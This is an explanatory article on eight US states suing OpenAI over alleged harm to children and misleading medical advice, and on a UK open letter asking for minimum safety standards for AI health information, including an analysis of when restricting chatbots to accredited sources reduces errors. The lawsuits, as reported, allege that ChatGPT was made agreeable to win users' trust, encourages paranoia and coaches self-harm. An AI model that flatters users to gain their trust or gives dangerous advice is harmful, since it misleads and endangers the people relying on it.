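On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa's complaint alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others.

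The argument about medical advice concerns trust as well as accuracy. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states contend that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice". Her statement includes no example of such advice.

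A consumer protection case can rest on what a company told the public, so it avoids the question of whether ChatGPT is a medical device. In such a case, a state can usually seek penalties and a court order that changes the product, but a parent who wants compensation for a child's injury will generally need a separate claim.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It said it would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", and cited its parental controls, break reminders and the outside experts who review its policies. This response addresses the complaints about children much more directly than the one about medical advice. No court has yet tested the allegations in these suits, but similar suits have had results. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state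 over harm to children. The settlement also requires stronger safety measures on Facebook and Instagram.

### The open letter

British health organisations want standards set before errors lead to lawsuits. On 2 November 2026, the Patient Information Forum published an open letter to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, with 115 signatories. They want priority for verified British sources, and they want the government to bring AI companies, regulators, the health service and patient groups together to agree minimum safety standards. They also ask for monitoring of how AI answers affect patient safety and health inequalities, guidance on high-risk subjects where a system should send people to trusted services, and compulsory warnings that AI-generated health information may be inaccurate.

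The forum's summary of these demands mentions neither a complaints route nor compensation. The forum had separately urged the MHRA to regulate health-advice models as medical devices, according to The Pharma Letter's *AI models providing health information must operate within a regulatory framework*. Such regulation would help the parent with the wrong dose more than a warning label would, because it would bring in the duty to report serious incidents.

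The letter's evidence shows a real concern but doesn't measure how often AI answers are wrong. The Patient Information Forum's *Nearly half of PIF members report misinformation in AI overviews* describes a survey of 62 member organisations between August and October 2025. Nearly half had seen inaccuracies about their subject in AI overviews, and nearly one in ten had evidence that misinformation had affected their users. Members who had spotted a mistake may have been more likely to respond, and a member that saw one bad overview in a year would count the same as a member that saw one every day.

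Liver UK (2026), a charity that signed the letter, adds that six in ten UK clinicians have had to correct AI-generated misinformation. It also reports that four in ten people saw misleading health information online in late 2025, up from one in ten in 2023, but that figure includes posts written by people. Knut Schroeder, a GP in Bristol, said in the forum's announcement that some patients delay seeking care for serious symptoms, others arrive frightened by a wrong self-diagnosis, and undoing both takes up time in appointments.

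Neither the government nor any AI company seems to have replied publicly by early December. In a letter to a parliamentary committee in September, before the open letter appeared, Narayan (2026) wrote only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government is also late in responding to Parliament's human rights committee, which had named the right to an effective remedy as one of three principles for regulating AI. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) says ministers missed the deadline of 14 November.

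### The case against accredited sources only

Some critics of such proposals worry that a chatbot limited to accredited pages would refuse too many questions, such as one from a parent about to fly abroad with a child on an epilepsy drug. Sophie Randall, the forum's director, accepts that AI gives quick and accessible answers, particularly to people who struggle to reach the health service. In Digital Health's *One in four UK patients using AI and social media* (2025), the chief executive of the Patients Association says much the same about patients facing "a system under real pressure".

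Whether a restriction helps depends on what people do after a refusal. Suppose an unrestricted chatbot gives wrong advice on a share e of questions. A restricted one covers only a share k and is wrong on a share r of those. If a share h of the people it turns away end up with wrong advice from somewhere else, the restriction reduces errors when

k × r + (1 − k) × h < e

If a model answering from its weights gets 5% of questions wrong, and one restricted to accredited sources covers 70% of questions and gets 2% of those wrong, the restriction reduces errors only if fewer than 12% of the people turned away go wrong. A parent who is turned away will probably do better than that by phoning a pharmacist, but probably not by guessing. For common medicines, accredited sources might cover 95% of dose questions, and then the restriction reduces errors as long as fewer than 62% of those turned away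 go wrong. These figures are invented, but they suggest restricting answers about doses of common medicines long before answers to open-ended questions about symptoms.

The other objection is that accreditation protects organisations that already have it. The forum's members have a stake in this. In its survey, more than six in ten had seen visits to their websites fall since AI overviews began, most commonly by 11% to 25%, and one in ten said this was affecting their income. A new charity for a rare disease, without the staff to pass a yearly assessment, could disappear from AI answers even if its page were the best available. Large AI companies could also afford licences for accredited material that a start-up couldn't.

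The letter asks AI systems to prioritise accredited sources, but it doesn't ask them to exclude all others. A chatbot could still answer the question about the flight and label the parts that no accredited page supports. Established organisations would keep their advantage because readers go to the top of the list, but a government could reduce it by paying for small charities' assessments.

Neither version fixes problems in the conversation between the patient and the chatbot. In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman (2026) argues for teaching the public to use these tools. The trial by Bean and colleagues supports the view that the conversation is the weak point, because participants often left out important details. But teaching puts more of the responsibility on patients. A well-taught parent might remember to give the child's age and weight,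 but would still have no reason to doubt a dose that came with a link to NICE.
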